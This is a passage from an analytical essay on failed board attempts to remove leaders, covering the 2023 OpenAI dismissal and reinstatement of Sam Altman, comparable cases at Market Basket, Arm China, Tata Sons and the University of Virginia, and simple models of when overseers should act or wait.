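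### The WilmerHale review

A committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale on 8 December 2023. Its lawyers read more than 30,000 documents and conducted dozens of interviews. In March 2024, OpenAI published a summary of the findings but not the report itself, according to OODA Loop (2024).

WilmerHale found that the old board's public statement had accurately described its decision and the reasons for it. Taylor told reporters that the directors had acted in good faith. But the law firm also found that they had rushed the decision without notifying key partners, making a full inquiry, or letting Altman respond to their concerns. It concluded that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

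That conclusion is weaker than it may sound, because a board can be entitled to dismiss an executive without being obliged to. The published findings also do not establish whether Altman misled the directors. They describe a "breakdown in trust", which could have happened because he was dishonest or because the directors wrongly believed he was.

According to the summary, concerns about product safety and the pace of development did not cause the dismissal. Toner had likewise told the Wall Street Journal in December 2023 that the issue was trust. But trust and safety are hard to separate here. Sutskever's memo accused Altman of creating an environment "not conducive to the development of safe artificial general intelligence", meaning AI that outperforms people generally. Murati testified that Altman had not told the truth about whether a new model needed a review by OpenAI's internal safety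 board, according to Particle.news' *Mira Murati Testifies Sam Altman Misled Her on Safety Review*. If she is right, the directors had a safety problem even if the model was harmless, because they could not rely on what they were told about safety checks. Sutskever included the episode in his memo but later admitted that he knew about it only from Murati.

Altman helped choose the directors who commissioned the review, which is a reason to doubt its independence. But he took a risk in accepting one of them, Larry Summers. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, considered Summers too mercurial to be worth that risk and warned Altman that "your future would be decided by Larry".

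### Why the order did not hold

The directors do not seem to have expected much resistance, which helps explain why they had prepared so little. Sutskever said he had not expected employees "to feel strongly either way", and WilmerHale found that the old board thought the dismissal would ease OpenAI's management problems. Sutskever also said that the process was rushed because the board was inexperienced.

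Of everything that went wrong, Murati's refusal to act as the board's chief executive has the clearest evidence. Toner testified that Murati would not serve unless the board could "legitimize" its decision. Toner said that Murati was waiting to see which way the wind blew but "didn't realize that she was the wind". Toner thought Murati's own support was what would make the decision legitimate.

Murati, by contrast, testified that she backed Altman's return because the company was at catastrophic risk of falling apart. Her role in the decision to dismiss him is also disputed. She denied a report that she had complained to the board about Altman (Fortune, 2024), but Toner testified that conversations with her were a significant factor in the decision. Whatever her motives, Murati was supposed to carry out the dismissal and instead tried to reverse it within two days. When the board replaced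 her, the staff letter listed that as a further grievance.

A more willing successor might still have failed, since employees kept signing the letter after Shear publicly took the job. But Shear was an outsider who arrived after two days of turmoil, so his experience is weak evidence of what a well-prepared insider could have done on the Friday.

Sutskever's change of sides also mattered. With Altman and Brockman gone, the other three directors could still outvote him, but the board now seemed less likely to win. Early on Monday, Murati told Scott that they were "close to having the board resign". When Scott asked, "For real this time?", she answered that it seemed so, because Sutskever had signed the petition. By then, much of the staff was already in revolt. Sutskever testified that he reversed himself, in what he called "a Hail Mary", because he feared the instability would destroy OpenAI.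 His defection probably hastened the board's collapse, which had already begun.

Microsoft's offer made the threat to leave more credible because employees no longer had to find new jobs one by one. The letter named the new subsidiary as the place they would go. The offer also led people who did not want to work at Microsoft to sign. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, told the jury that she signed only because she feared the staff would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care less about safety.

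But Microsoft did not start the revolt. Brockman and several researchers resigned on Friday, and many others threatened to resign, before Nadella sent Altman the plan. Nadella said that hiring the team was "definitely not my preferred thing", and that the worst outcome would have been its members joining a competitor. Nobody knows how many of the signatories would have left.

Employees also had money at stake. Investors led by Thrive Capital were about to buy shares from them and other holders at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Clark, Holmes and Victor reported in *OpenAI’s $86 Billion Share Sale in Jeopardy Following Altman Firing* that the dismissal had put the sale in doubt. Heeter and Clark reported in *Thrive-Led OpenAI Tender to Continue After Altman Returns* that the sale of up to $1 billion of stock, and possibly more, was back on track once Altman returned.

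This probably influenced someone, but the evidence shows only that the motive existed. Sutskever owned shares and said he was not worried about losing them, and Campbell gave a reason unrelated to money. The share sale and Microsoft's offer probably reinforced each other. Employees could hope to rescue the sale by threatening to leave, and Microsoft's promise to match their pay meant they risked less if the threat failed.

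The most common criticism of the board is that it would not explain itself. Nadella could not get specifics from the directors and called the affair "amateur city". In their letter, employees attacked the board's process. While the board said little, Altman and Brockman could give their own version of events. McCauley testified that she and other directors heard reports that the two men were phoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup".

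Yet the two executives who knew the board's reasons best turned against it. Murati had supplied much of the evidence, and the directors went through their reasons with her again on Sunday night. Sutskever had written the memo. A fuller explanation might have won over other employees or kept Microsoft neutral, but it would not have kept these two on the board's side. It would also have been hard to give, because the board's best material came from Murati, who, according to Toner, seemed "totally uninterested" in telling her team about her part in the decision. If the directors had published the evidence without her support, she could have disowned it.

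The directors kept the plan secret because Sutskever feared that Altman would stop the attempt if he heard about it. The fear was reasonable, since Sutskever and Altman had just discussed removing Toner. But the secrecy also meant that the directors found out what Murati, Microsoft and the staff would do only after they had announced the decision.

### Did Altman end up stronger?

The attempt clearly weakened the people who had tried to oversee Altman, but it is much less clear that it lengthened his tenure. He was still chief executive when the trial ended in May 2026, though he might well have kept the job that long if the board had never dismissed him. Sutskever had long thought that nobody could remove Altman, and the old board might have lost its narrow majority at the next change of directors.

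The board's membership shows what happened to the overseers.

| Date | Directors | OpenAI executives among them |
|---|---|---|
| Before the dismissal | Altman, Brockman, Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley, Toner | 3 of 6 |
| After the dismissal | Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley, Toner | 1 of 4 |
| 29 November 2023 | Taylor, Summers, D'Angelo | 0 of 3 |
| March 2024 | Taylor, Summers, D'Angelo, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Nicole Seligman, Fidji Simo, Altman | 1 of 7 |
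| May 2026 | Taylor, D'Angelo, Desmond-Hellmann, Seligman, Zico Kolter, Paul Nakasone, Adebayo Ogunlesi, Altman | 1 of 8 |

Three of the four directors who dismissed Altman lost their seats within two weeks. Altman proposed the three-member board that replaced them and asked Microsoft's executives what they thought of possible members. In unredacted messages described by GeekWire, Scott gave a "strong, strong no" to Diane Greene, a former head of Google's cloud business. Nadella admitted in court that he had objected to her and one other candidate because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors. He also suggested Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation, who joined the board the following March.

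Nadella testified that Altman had started these discussions and that the board was free to ignore his suggestions. It had that right formally, but the old directors needed an agreement that would bring the staff back, and they could hardly get one without Altman's consent. A chief executive who had just survived dismissal therefore helped choose his next overseers, as did Microsoft, an investor with no vote.

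None of the people Nadella suggested for the board had a background in AI safety. When Musk's lawyer asked him why, Nadella said he did not think safety was the problem. Campbell told the jury she was concerned that the new members lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as those they replaced. The board later gained some safety experience. Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs its safety committee.

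The new board also has features an overseer might want. Altman is the only executive on it, whereas executives used to hold half the seats. Brockman has not regained his seat. In March 2024 the directors adopted new governance guidelines and added committees, including one on OpenAI's mission. These changes make the board formally more independent, but we cannot tell from them whether it could make a dismissal last.

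Altman probably became freer to act as potential critics left. Sutskever resigned in May 2024. Jan Leike, a senior safety researcher, left the same month and said that management did not intend to give his team the resources it had promised. OpenAI then disbanded the team, a move Fortune (2024) described as "unifying control in the hands of Altman and his allies". Murati left in September. At the end of the year, OpenAI dissolved another team, which had studied the risks of advanced AI, and Campbell also left.

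These departures resemble the purges that follow failed coups, but there is no sign that Altman forced out Sutskever or Murati. Sutskever said he left because he had "a big new vision" that suited a new company better. OpenAI was also becoming more commercial, so some safety staff might have left anyway. Few of those who left criticised the company publicly, but that is weak evidence that they were content. Fortune reported that, under a clause in their contracts, they could lose their shares for criticising it.

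Toner and McCauley see Altman's return to the board and the loss of safety staff as bad signs for OpenAI's "experiment in self-governance", according to Business Insider's *Former OpenAI board members say the company can't be trusted* (2024). They are hardly neutral, but their conclusion goes against their earlier hopes. In *AI firms mustn’t govern themselves, say ex-members of OpenAI’s board* (2024), they write that they were "cautiously optimistic" about the company's structure when they joined. They now believe that self-governance cannot reliably withstand the profit motive, and they want governments to regulate AI companies.

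The new board has publicly supported Altman. Its members unanimously concluded in March 2024 that he and Brockman were the right leaders. At the trial, Taylor said Altman had "done a great job as CEO" and that the directors had unanimously rejected Musk's bid to buy OpenAI, according to The Slop. But boards usually settle disagreements in private, so these statements cannot show whether the directors have ever refused Altman something he wanted.

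Surviving the dismissal did not protect Altman from later challenges. Musk's lawsuit also sought to remove him. It failed, but it made his former colleagues testify under oath about his honesty while OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public. Musk had his own quarrel with OpenAI and might have sued anyway, but without the dismissal his lawyers would have had no 52-page memo to show the jury and less reason to question Toner, McCauley and Murati.

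Microsoft may have gained more than Altman did. During the crisis, Nadella called for changes in OpenAI's governance and said that "surprises are bad" (Jones, 2023, *After being blindsided by Sam Altman firing, Satya Nadella vows OpenAI governance*). He got an observer on the board and a say in who joined it. Altman kept his job but learned how much he had depended on an investor whose interests might not always match his.

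The dismissal is less clearly the cause of the attention OpenAI later received from state officials. The attorneys general of California and Delaware played a part in its 2025 restructuring, and the old board's failure may have made them more sceptical that the nonprofit could control the company. But the judge in Musk's case disallowed most questions about their role, so the trial did little to establish a connection. Attorneys general supervise charities and would probably have examined a restructuring of this size even without the dismissal.

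## Reversed and resisted dismissals at other organisations

A dismissed executive can resist a board even when no company like Microsoft is ready to hire the staff. Arthur T. Demoulas of the supermarket chain Market Basket had the support of store workers and customers. Allen Wu of Arm China kept the company's official stamp, which was used to authorise its documents. Cyrus Mistry of Tata Sons went to court. Teresa Sullivan of the University of Virginia was helped by her professors and eventually by a state governor who wanted the dispute settled.

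| Dismissal | Who had formal power | Who settled the matter | Time taken | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market Basket, 2014 | The board | Staff, customers and suppliers | About two months | Reversed |
| Market Basket, 2025 | The board | Staff and majority owners, then a court | About eleven months | Held |
| Arm China, 2020 | The board | Shenzhen's company registry | Almost two years | Blocked, then enforced |
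| Tata Sons, 2016 | The board | The majority owner, then India's Supreme Court | Almost four and a half years | Held |
| University of Virginia, 2012 | The Board of Visitors | Faculty, deans and the governor | 16 days | Reversed |

### The revolt at Market Basket

Two branches of the Demoulas family owned Market Basket, a discount grocery chain in New England. Arthur T. Demoulas became its chief executive in 2008. Laster (2026), the Delaware judge who heard a later case, *DSM HoldCo, Inc. v. Demoulas*, gives the fullest account of his time there and calls him an excellent operator who saw little need for board oversight. In 2012 Demoulas told the directors, "There's only one boss in the company."

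In June 2014 a relative who had usually sided with Demoulas began siding with Demoulas's cousins, which gave them a majority of the votes. The cousins replaced two directors, and the new board fired Demoulas for withholding information and refusing to meet its members.

The board had successors ready, but workers and suppliers would not cooperate. WBUR's *New Market Basket CEOs urge employees to return to work* (2014) described empty shelves and workers asking customers to shop elsewhere. Suppliers refused to fill orders. The management scholar Kochan (2014), in *What the Market Basket deal says about American workers*, was struck that senior executives, store managers, clerks and warehouse workers protested together. The company fired eight leaders of the protest on 20 July, and about 5,000 people demonstrated the next day, according to OnLabor's *A Backgrounder*. Market Basket lost hundreds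 of millions of dollars in revenue and came close to bankruptcy.

NPR (2025) recalled that workers told reporters they valued their relationships with Demoulas and feared new executives would cut their bonuses. Laster thinks the revolt was also partly directed from above. Demoulas had asked his top lieutenant more than once whether they could get store managers to lock the doors if the other side of the family fired him. Demoulas denies any part in the revolt. Managers may well have started the walkout, but they could hardly have kept 25,000 employees and most of the customers on their side for six weeks if those people had not cared who ran the company.

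The cousins gave in and sold their 50.5 per cent to Demoulas and his three sisters for $1.6 billion, nearly all of it borrowed, and Demoulas went back to work. The people who had tried to remove him lost the company but left with a fortune, whereas rulers usually punish failed plotters.

The deal also changed who could dismiss Demoulas. It left him with about 28 per cent of the shares and each sister with about 20 per cent, so the sisters together could choose every director. For several years this made no difference, because the new board was friendly to him. Demoulas later could not think of anything he had wanted that those directors voted against. He had clearly gained freedom from his board, though he had been calling himself the only boss well before anyone tried to fire him.

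### What the second board did differently

The sisters felt shut out of the business. Between 2019 and 2023 they put three outsiders on the five-member board, one at a time, hoping at first that a new director would be enough to make their brother more open. In August 2024 the outsiders asked him for budgets, a say over projects costing more than $10 million, presentations from other managers, and a successor who was not one of his children. They also asked him not to celebrate the 2014 walkout. A publicity campaign for its tenth anniversary began five days later, and he made little progress on the other requests. In January 2025 he asked each director in turn whether they would fire him.

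The three outsiders then prepared for a fight. They lined up a possible interim chief executive and asked a recently retired manager whether staff would walk out again. He doubted they would. In April two sources told them that Demoulas's lieutenants were pressing store managers to choose sides. They also learned that he had paid employees $15 million in bonuses to thank them for 2014, without asking the board. They hired lawyers and three public relations firms, drafted the letters and press statements, and formed a committee with only themselves as members so that Demoulas's last ally on the board could not warn him.

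On 28 May 2025 they suspended Demoulas on full pay while a law firm investigated. They also suspended his chief lieutenants, his two children and his brother-in-law, removing the people most able to organise a walkout. WBUR (2025) reported that the company immediately announced that wages, benefits and the profit-sharing plan would stay the same. This addressed one of the main fears behind the first revolt.

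The board named nobody to take over, which an overseer should avoid, and a group of existing executives ran the company between them. Two weeks later, Chesto (2025) found in *What's happening inside Market Basket?* that no leader had emerged. Two head-office workers who supported Demoulas described the place as confusing and stressful, but the board's chair said sales were up and the stores were running normally. A supermarket chain can probably manage without a chief executive for longer than a company whose staff are considering leaving.

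Demoulas hired a publicist, whose firm set up a website attacking the directors and his sisters and printing their contact details. They received death threats. A retired insurance executive called for a boycott in the *Boston Globe*, and two suspended lieutenants toured more than 25 company sites to rally support until a court ordered them to stop. But this time employees kept working, according to *The Salem News* (2025). After mediation failed, the board dismissed Demoulas on 9 September and went to court the same day to have the dismissal confirmed (DSM HoldCo, *Verified Complaint Pursuant to 8 Del. C. § 225(a)*, 2025).

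Laster ruled for the directors in April 2026. By then nobody disputed that they had the legal power to act, so Demoulas had to prove that they had used it in bad faith, to serve his sisters rather than the company, and he failed. Delaware judges ask only whether directors acted honestly, with care and for a rational purpose, so the ruling does not mean that the dismissal was wise. Laster wrote that "only time will tell" how the decision turns out.

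*There's Only One Boss* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Goodwin, takes the case as a reminder that good process often determines the outcome. The directors had spent months putting their requests to Demoulas before acting, which certainly helped. But the process had flaws. The directors did not verify the rumours of a walkout, and one of them gave a newspaper a damaging second-hand quotation whose source he could not remember. The law firm that investigated Demoulas also represented the board against him.

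Ownership may explain the difference between 2014 and 2025 as much as preparation does. In 2014 Demoulas and his sisters held almost half the shares and could offer to buy the rest, so the protesters had a plausible way to win. In 2025 the sisters together held about 60 per cent, and two of them testified that they did not intend to sell. A second walkout would have hurt the business without giving Demoulas an obvious way to return.

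Demoulas decided not to appeal, and his spokeswoman said that courts "overwhelmingly favor" boards' decisions, Boston 25 News reported. The company promoted Chuck Casassa, who had started as a bagger at 14, to president and left the chief executive post vacant, according to Mass Market Retailers' *Market Basket names Chuck Casassa president*. Later in 2026, the chain came first among more than 1,000 employers in a U.S. News ranking based partly on employee reviews, Boston 25 News reported. However, some customers have noticed higher prices, according to Concord Monitor's *Operations director will take over as Market Basket president* (2026).

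### The company seal at Arm China

Arm China licenses the chip designs of the British company Arm to Chinese customers. Arm owned 47.3 per cent of it and the Chinese investment firm Hopu owned 36 per cent, according to Yicai Global's *Battle for Control of Arm’s China JV Rages On*. In June 2020 Arm China's board voted 7–1 to remove its chief executive, Allen Wu. SemiAnalysis' *The semiconductor heist of the century* reports that he had offered customers discounts if they invested in his own firm. Wu denied any conflict of interest.

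He also stayed in his post. Within days, Arm China announced that the board had not convened the meeting properly and that Wu was still in charge, as Yicai Global's *Board decision to replace CEO is illegal, Arm China says* reported. He could issue the announcement in the company's name because he held its seal and was still its registered legal representative.

A Chinese company's seal, or chop, serves the purpose of an authorised signature elsewhere, so whoever stamps a contract with it can bind the company. The public register names one person, the legal representative, as able to act for the company, and the business licence carries that person's name. Banks, courts and government offices check these things and do not usually ask how the board voted. A board can appoint a new representative, but that person then has to get the register changed, which normally means applying in the company's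 name with documents the old representative is holding. Wu even tried to dismiss the executives the board had chosen to replace him, according to PC Gamer's *Arm China finally boots rogue CEO that's held it hostage*.

The stalemate lasted until April 2022. The board, now unanimous, voted again and appointed Renchen Liu and Eric Chen as joint chief executives. This time the Shenzhen authorities registered Liu as legal representative, the shareholders announced in a statement published by Arm (2022). The authorities also issued him a new seal and licence, which made Wu's old ones useless. Wu again refused to leave, ITPro's *Arm China CEO refuses to step down despite being dismissed* reported, but he no longer had the means to block his removal.

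Wu's side still ran Arm China's official social media account and used it to publish a letter of support that it said more than 430 staff had signed (Goh and Lee, 2022). The letter made little difference, whereas a similar one decided the contest at OpenAI. This may be because the Arm China signatories had not threatened to leave, and some may have signed because Wu was still their boss.

Experts who spoke to the South China Morning Post thought the new registration meant that Wu had lost political backing as well as his legal grounds. Chen had been leading talks with the Chinese government for SoftBank, Arm's Japanese owner. SoftBank had also just given up on selling Arm to the chipmaker Nvidia and was planning a stock market listing instead, which gave it a new reason to settle the dispute. The board's formal power had barely changed in two years, but a government office had now agreed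 to act on it.

Wu therefore stayed in charge for almost two more years, during which the directors could do little about how he ran the company. He eventually lost his post, while the owners kept theirs. China has since made this kind of resistance harder. Under the company law that took effect in July 2024, the new legal representative signs the application to change the register, so the old one cannot block the change by withholding a signature.

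Similar problems can arise without a seal. A bank will go on honouring the signatures it has on file until someone with authority changes them, and whoever has the administrator's password controls a computer system. In 2008 Terry Childs, an engineer who ran San Francisco's municipal network, refused to give his managers the passwords. He held out for more than a week after his arrest, until the mayor visited him in jail. Childs was not a leader and no board was trying to remove him, but his managers, much like Arm China's directors, had the right to take control but no means of doing so.

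### Cyrus Mistry and Tata Sons

Tata Sons is the holding company of the Tata group, whose products include steel, cars and software. A set of charities, the Tata Trusts, owns about two-thirds of Tata Sons, and the family of Cyrus Mistry owned about 18 per cent. Mistry had chaired the company since 2012. On 24 October 2016 the board removed him without warning and brought back his predecessor, Ratan Tata, as interim chairman.

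Mistry no longer chaired the holding company, Tata Sons, but he still chaired several of the businesses below it, including Tata Steel and Tata Motors. Independent directors at two of them publicly supported him. Tata Sons then called shareholder meetings to vote him off each board. It was certain to win at Tata Consultancy Services, the most valuable company in the group, because it owned nearly three-quarters of the shares. Mistry resigned from the other main boards six days after losing that vote in December, less than two months after his dismissal.

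The legal fight took far longer. Companies belonging to Mistry's family argued that the majority had oppressed them as minority shareholders. A first tribunal rejected the claim in 2018. In December 2019 an appeal tribunal accepted it, declared the removal illegal and ordered Mistry's reinstatement, but gave Tata Sons four weeks to appeal before the order took effect. Mistry said he wanted only a board seat for his family's side, not his old job. The Supreme Court suspended the order in January 2020 and overturned it in March 2021, holding that removing a chairman does not by itself oppress the shareholders who supported him. The judges also pointed out that Mistry's term would have ended in March 2017 anyway.

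The tribunal formally restored Mistry, but Natarajan Chandrasekaran, chairman since early 2017, ran the group throughout. By the time of the ruling, managers and banks had been dealing with Chandrasekaran for almost three years, and they never had to choose between the two men. Delay usually helps whoever is in office, which here was the board's choice but at Arm China was the man the board had dismissed.

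Mistry died in a car accident in 2022. His family kept its shares. The trusts kept control, but they went through more than four years of litigation and much embarrassing publicity about how they used that control.

### Sixteen days at the University of Virginia

Virginia's governor appoints the University of Virginia's Board of Visitors, which hires and dismisses the university's president. In June 2012 the board's head, the property developer Helen Dragas, told Teresa Sullivan, who had been president for less than two years, that the board wanted her resignation. Dragas had sounded out the members individually and believed that nearly all of them supported her, but they had not met to discuss it or voted. Sullivan agreed to resign, and the university announced it on Sunday 10 June. Dragas said the university needed to change faster, citing threats such as online education, but she gave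 no example of anything Sullivan had done wrong.

Professors objected to the secrecy at least as much as to the decision. The faculty senate declared no confidence in the board, donors complained, and about 2,000 people gathered on the lawn while the board met on 18 June. Tenured professors are hard to dismiss, so they risked little by siding with a president who might lose.

The board met until after two in the morning and named a dean, Carl Zeithaml, as interim president. The deputy head of the board resigned the same day. Zeithaml suspended his involvement on Friday, after most of the other deans had called for Sullivan's return, which left the board without a successor to Sullivan. That evening the governor, Bob McDonnell, told the members to settle the matter at their next meeting or he would ask all of them to resign, but he took no side on what they should decide. On 26 June all the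 members, including Dragas, voted to reinstate Sullivan.

Much of this resembles what happened at OpenAI, including the thin explanation and the interim leader who would not carry on, but the outcome for the overseers was different. McDonnell reappointed Dragas within days, and she led the board for another year. In early 2013 Sullivan complained that Dragas had given her 65 goals to meet, which suggests that the reinstated president was still under close supervision. Sullivan stayed until 2018, a fairly ordinary length of service. The accreditor put the university on warning for a year, partly over whether a minority of the board had been able to act for the whole, and the board tightened its rules.

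### Proxy contests and failed takeovers

Four cases are too few to show what usually happens to executives who survive an attempt to remove them. Nobody seems to have collected a sample of boards that dismissed a chief executive and had to take him back. However, financial economists have studied two related kinds of challenge, normally against both management and the board that supports it.

In a *proxy contest*, dissident shareholders nominate their own candidates for the board and ask other shareholders to vote for them. *Proxy Contests and the Governance of Publicly Held Corporations* (DeAngelo and DeAngelo, 1989) studied 60 contests at American listed companies between 1978 and 1985. Most dissidents failed to win a majority of the seats. Yet three years later, fewer than a fifth of the companies were still independent and listed with the same managers in charge. The study traced many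 of the resignations, sales and liquidations directly to the dissidents.

That is a remarkably high rate of departure for managers who had mostly won, but it probably overstates the effect of a failed challenge. The figure includes the contests that dissidents won. Takeovers were also common in the 1980s, and dissidents tend to pick companies that are doing badly, whose managers are more likely to leave anyway.

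Fos and Tsoutsoura (2014) avoided that last problem in *Shareholder Democracy in Play*, which covers all American proxy contests from 1996 to 2010. Many companies stagger their directors' terms. On a board of nine, for example, three seats might come up for election each year, in an order fixed long before any contest. If dissidents launch a contest in a given year, only three directors face it, although all nine serve on the board of the same struggling company. Fos and Tsoutsoura compared the two groups and found that directors who faced a contest went on to lose more board seats, including seats at companies not involved in it. Other companies apparently thought less of them or wanted to avoid trouble. The study covers directors' careers, so it does not show whether chief executives lose power inside the company.

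Hostile takeovers provide the evidence closest to the question. Denis and Serrano (1996), in *Active Investors and Management Turnover Following Unsuccessful Control Contests*, followed 98 American companies that outsiders tried and failed to take over between 1983 and 1989. In 34 per cent of them, the top executive left between the start of the contest and two years after its end. Roughly 10 per cent of top executives at large American companies left each year in that period, so turnover after failed takeovers was higher than usual, but not dramatically.

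Departures were concentrated in poorly performing companies where investors with no ties to management bought large blocks of shares during or soon after the takeover contest. These investors often took board seats and pressed for changes. Where nobody bought such a block, managers seemed able to stay in office longer, even though their companies had performed just as badly. A failed takeover could thus leave a bad manager more secure if no such investor arrived.

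Block buyers may have chosen companies where they already expected the manager to lose their job, in which case their arrival did not cause all of the departures. But the pattern fits Market Basket fairly well. Demoulas was secure while the owners were content to leave him alone, and he lost his job after they had spent five years changing the board.

### Why surviving is worth less in a company

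An executive who survives a challenge cannot imprison his opponents, as a dictator can, or confiscate their shares. He can only persuade the owners to sell, as Demoulas did with his cousins, and he then has new owners to answer to. At Tata and Arm China, the people with formal power stayed in place throughout the dispute. At Virginia, the governor could have replaced the whole board but chose to keep the woman who had led the attempt. Among these cases, the overseers lost their position only at Market Basket in 2014, where they were also the owners and sold their shares.

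Owners can also try again at little personal risk. Listed companies elect all their directors every year, or a third of them if terms are staggered, so a shareholder who loses one vote can nominate candidates at the next. The second attempt can be better than the first. The directors who suspended Demoulas in 2025 had studied what went wrong in 2014. They expected Demoulas, who had also learned from it, to repeat a tactic that had worked.

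Markets make a difference mostly because they let newcomers in. After a failed bid, every investor knows that somebody thought the company could be worth more under different managers, and anyone who agrees can buy shares and try again. Outsiders cannot buy a stake in a dictatorship's ruling council. Nor could they buy a large stake in Market Basket or Tata Sons on the stock exchange, because neither was listed, and a public university has no shares. At such companies and universities, an executive who survives one attempt faces a second serious one only if somebody inside the existing structure, such as a majority owner or a governor, still wants it and can choose who sits on the board.

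## What a failed use costs, and when to act, wait or take a smaller step

Market Basket's owners removed Arthur T. Demoulas on their second attempt, with a different board and a much better plan. Other overseers may have to try again with the same powers, among people who have just seen those powers fail.

A power to dismiss works as a threat even when nobody uses it. The economist Thomas Schelling worked out the logic of such threats during the Cold War. Carrying out a nuclear threat would be a disaster for both sides, so the threat deters only an adversary who believes it would be carried out anyway. One way to make a threat believable is to give up the option of backing down, as an army does when it burns the bridges behind it. Ayres and Braithwaite (1992), in *The Benign Big Gun*, a chapter of their book on regulation, compare giving up that option to passing a law that leaves officials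 no discretion over the punishment for an offence.

A commitment of this kind can persuade an incumbent that the overseer will give the order, but not that anyone will carry it out. OpenAI's directors were willing to dismiss Altman, but the people who had to implement the decision refused to.

### How a dictator's allies lose their threat

*Power Sharing and Leadership Dynamics in Authoritarian Regimes* (Svolik, 2009) models a dictator who needs allies to govern but wants to take some of their power. No court can enforce the bargain between them, so the allies can restrain him only by threatening a coup. They also cannot see everything he does.

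Suppose the dictator quietly puts a friend in charge of a police unit. The allies could rebel, but they might lose, and one police unit hardly seems worth the risk. If they do nothing, he becomes a little stronger and their next rebellion a little less likely to succeed. Svolik's later book, *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, explains that even slight doubt about a rebellion's success limits what the allies can deter. After several successful power grabs, a *contested* autocrat, whom the allies can still threaten, may become an *established* one, whom they can't.

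Insiders are a real threat to an authoritarian leader until he becomes established. Svolik counted 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008 and whose manner of exit was clear. Insiders removed 205 of them. Established autocrats tend to lose power in other ways. For example, a foreign invasion ended Saddam Hussein's rule, and a stroke ended Stalin's.

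A related model, by Boix and Svolik (2009), in *The Foundations of Limited Authoritarian Government*, makes it possible to work out what a failed rebellion changes. Each ally receives a benefit *b* from a ruler who keeps his promises. A challenger offers a better deal, but anyone who joins a failed rebellion suffers a punishment *r*. The rebellion succeeds if more than a share *s* of the allies join. Each ally has a slightly different impression of what the challenger is offering, so nobody can be sure what the others will do. An ally who is exactly on the fence then has no idea how many others will join, and puts the chance of failure at *s*. Setting the two choices equal, such an ally joins if the challenger's offer is worth more than

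s × (b + r).

With b = 2, r = 6 and s = 0.5, the challenger must offer more than 4. Suppose a rebellion fails and the ruler replaces some commanders with loyal ones, so that the next rebellion needs 80 per cent of the remaining allies. Even if the ruler then breaks his promise and pays those allies nothing, the challenger must offer more than 0.8 × 6 = 4.8, so the ruler is safer than when he kept his promise.

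Boix and Svolik argue that facts such as the distribution of power matter more to a rebellion than shared expectations do. This usefully qualifies Singh's view of coups as contests over expectations. If they are right, a failed intervention does lasting damage mainly when the incumbent can use it to change those facts, for instance by choosing new directors. The University of Virginia's reinstated president had no opportunity to do this.

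Unlike a dictator's allies, boards can also ask a court to rule on who is in charge. A board's threat to remove a leader should therefore survive small breaches better than a threat of rebellion does, provided the court rules before the implementers have decided to follow the incumbent.

### What one failure does to belief

Onlookers often can't tell whether an overseer's power is real (implementers would usually obey) or hollow. A failed attempt to use that power is evidence that it is hollow. The numbers here are invented to show how much one failure could change onlookers' minds.

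Suppose people think there is a 0.6 chance that a board's power to dismiss is real. A real power succeeds 90 per cent of the time, and a hollow one succeeds 20 per cent of the time through luck or a weak opponent. The chance that a dismissal succeeds is then

0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62.

The chance that the power is real and the dismissal fails is 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06, and the chance that the power is hollow and the dismissal fails is 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. After a failure, the chance that the power is real is therefore 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.32), or about 0.16, and the next attempt has only a 31 per cent chance of success.

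| What people have seen | Chance the power is real | Chance the next attempt succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| No attempt | 0.60 | 62% |
| One success | 0.87 | 81% |
| One failure | 0.16 | 31% |
| Two failures | 0.02 | 22% |
| One failure, obviously bungled | 0.48 | 54% |

The last row assumes that even a real power would succeed only half the time if the overseer used it that badly. The higher chances in that row may be some comfort to a board that acted hastily, but only if onlookers blame the failure on its haste.

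The incumbent also draws conclusions from a failed attempt. If his job is worth 10 to him and a forbidden project is worth 4, a 62 per cent chance of dismissal gives him an expected loss of 6.2, so he leaves the project alone. At 31 per cent the expected loss is 3.1, and he goes ahead. A modest further drop in the credibility of dismissal can therefore change his behaviour suddenly, if it brings the expected loss below the value of the project.

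If the power never worked, the overseer who tries to use it and fails loses a successful bluff, which could have restrained people for years. But anyone who was relying on the overseer now knows that the power doesn't work and may be able to repair it. After Allen Wu ignored his dismissal, the directors of Arm China knew that they needed the company registry's support.

### When acting beats waiting

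An overseer who is thinking of acting has to weigh the chance of success, *p*, against three other quantities. *B* is the benefit if the intervention succeeds, *F* is the cost if it fails, and *W* is the value of waiting. Acting is better than waiting if

p × B − (1 − p) × F > W,

which rearranges to

p > (W + F) / (B + F).

*F* should include lost credibility and is larger where the rules bar a second attempt for a year. *W* is positive if the overseer can still do some good by staying in place, and negative if the situation is getting worse. The figures in this table are illustrative, and only their relative sizes matter.

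| Option | B | F | W | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0.50 |
| Smaller step that achieves most of the aim | 8 | 1 | 2 | 0.33 |
| Smaller step that achieves half of the aim | 5 | 1 | 2 | 0.50 |
| Removal while the incumbent is gathering power | 10 | 6 | −2 | 0.25 |

A *smaller step* is an intervention short of removal, such as a demand for information, a delay or a temporary suspension. It usually does less harm if it fails, but it isn't always easier to justify, because it also achieves less if it succeeds. A step that achieves half of the aim can need the same chance of success as removal.

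An option that passes the test is better than doing nothing, but may not be the best choice. At a 0.62 chance of success, removal is worth 3.9 on average, compared with 4.6 for the stronger of the two smaller steps and 2.7 for the weaker one. After one failure, when the chance is 0.31, an overseer should wait unless waiting is harmful, as it is when the incumbent is gathering power.

An overseer can also use the time spent waiting to prepare. With a 0.45 chance of removing an incumbent, an overseer would gain 1.2 on average by acting now. If three months of finding a successor and talking to the bank raised the chance to 0.65, the average gain would rise to 4.4. The delay is worthwhile unless the incumbent can do more harm in the meantime than the 3.2 gained by waiting.

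The weak point of any such calculation is *p*, which depends heavily on what a few people do in the first hours. Overseers can misjudge it badly, as OpenAI's directors did. An overseer who can't explain why implementers would obey should assume that *p* is lower than it feels.

### A power that nobody uses

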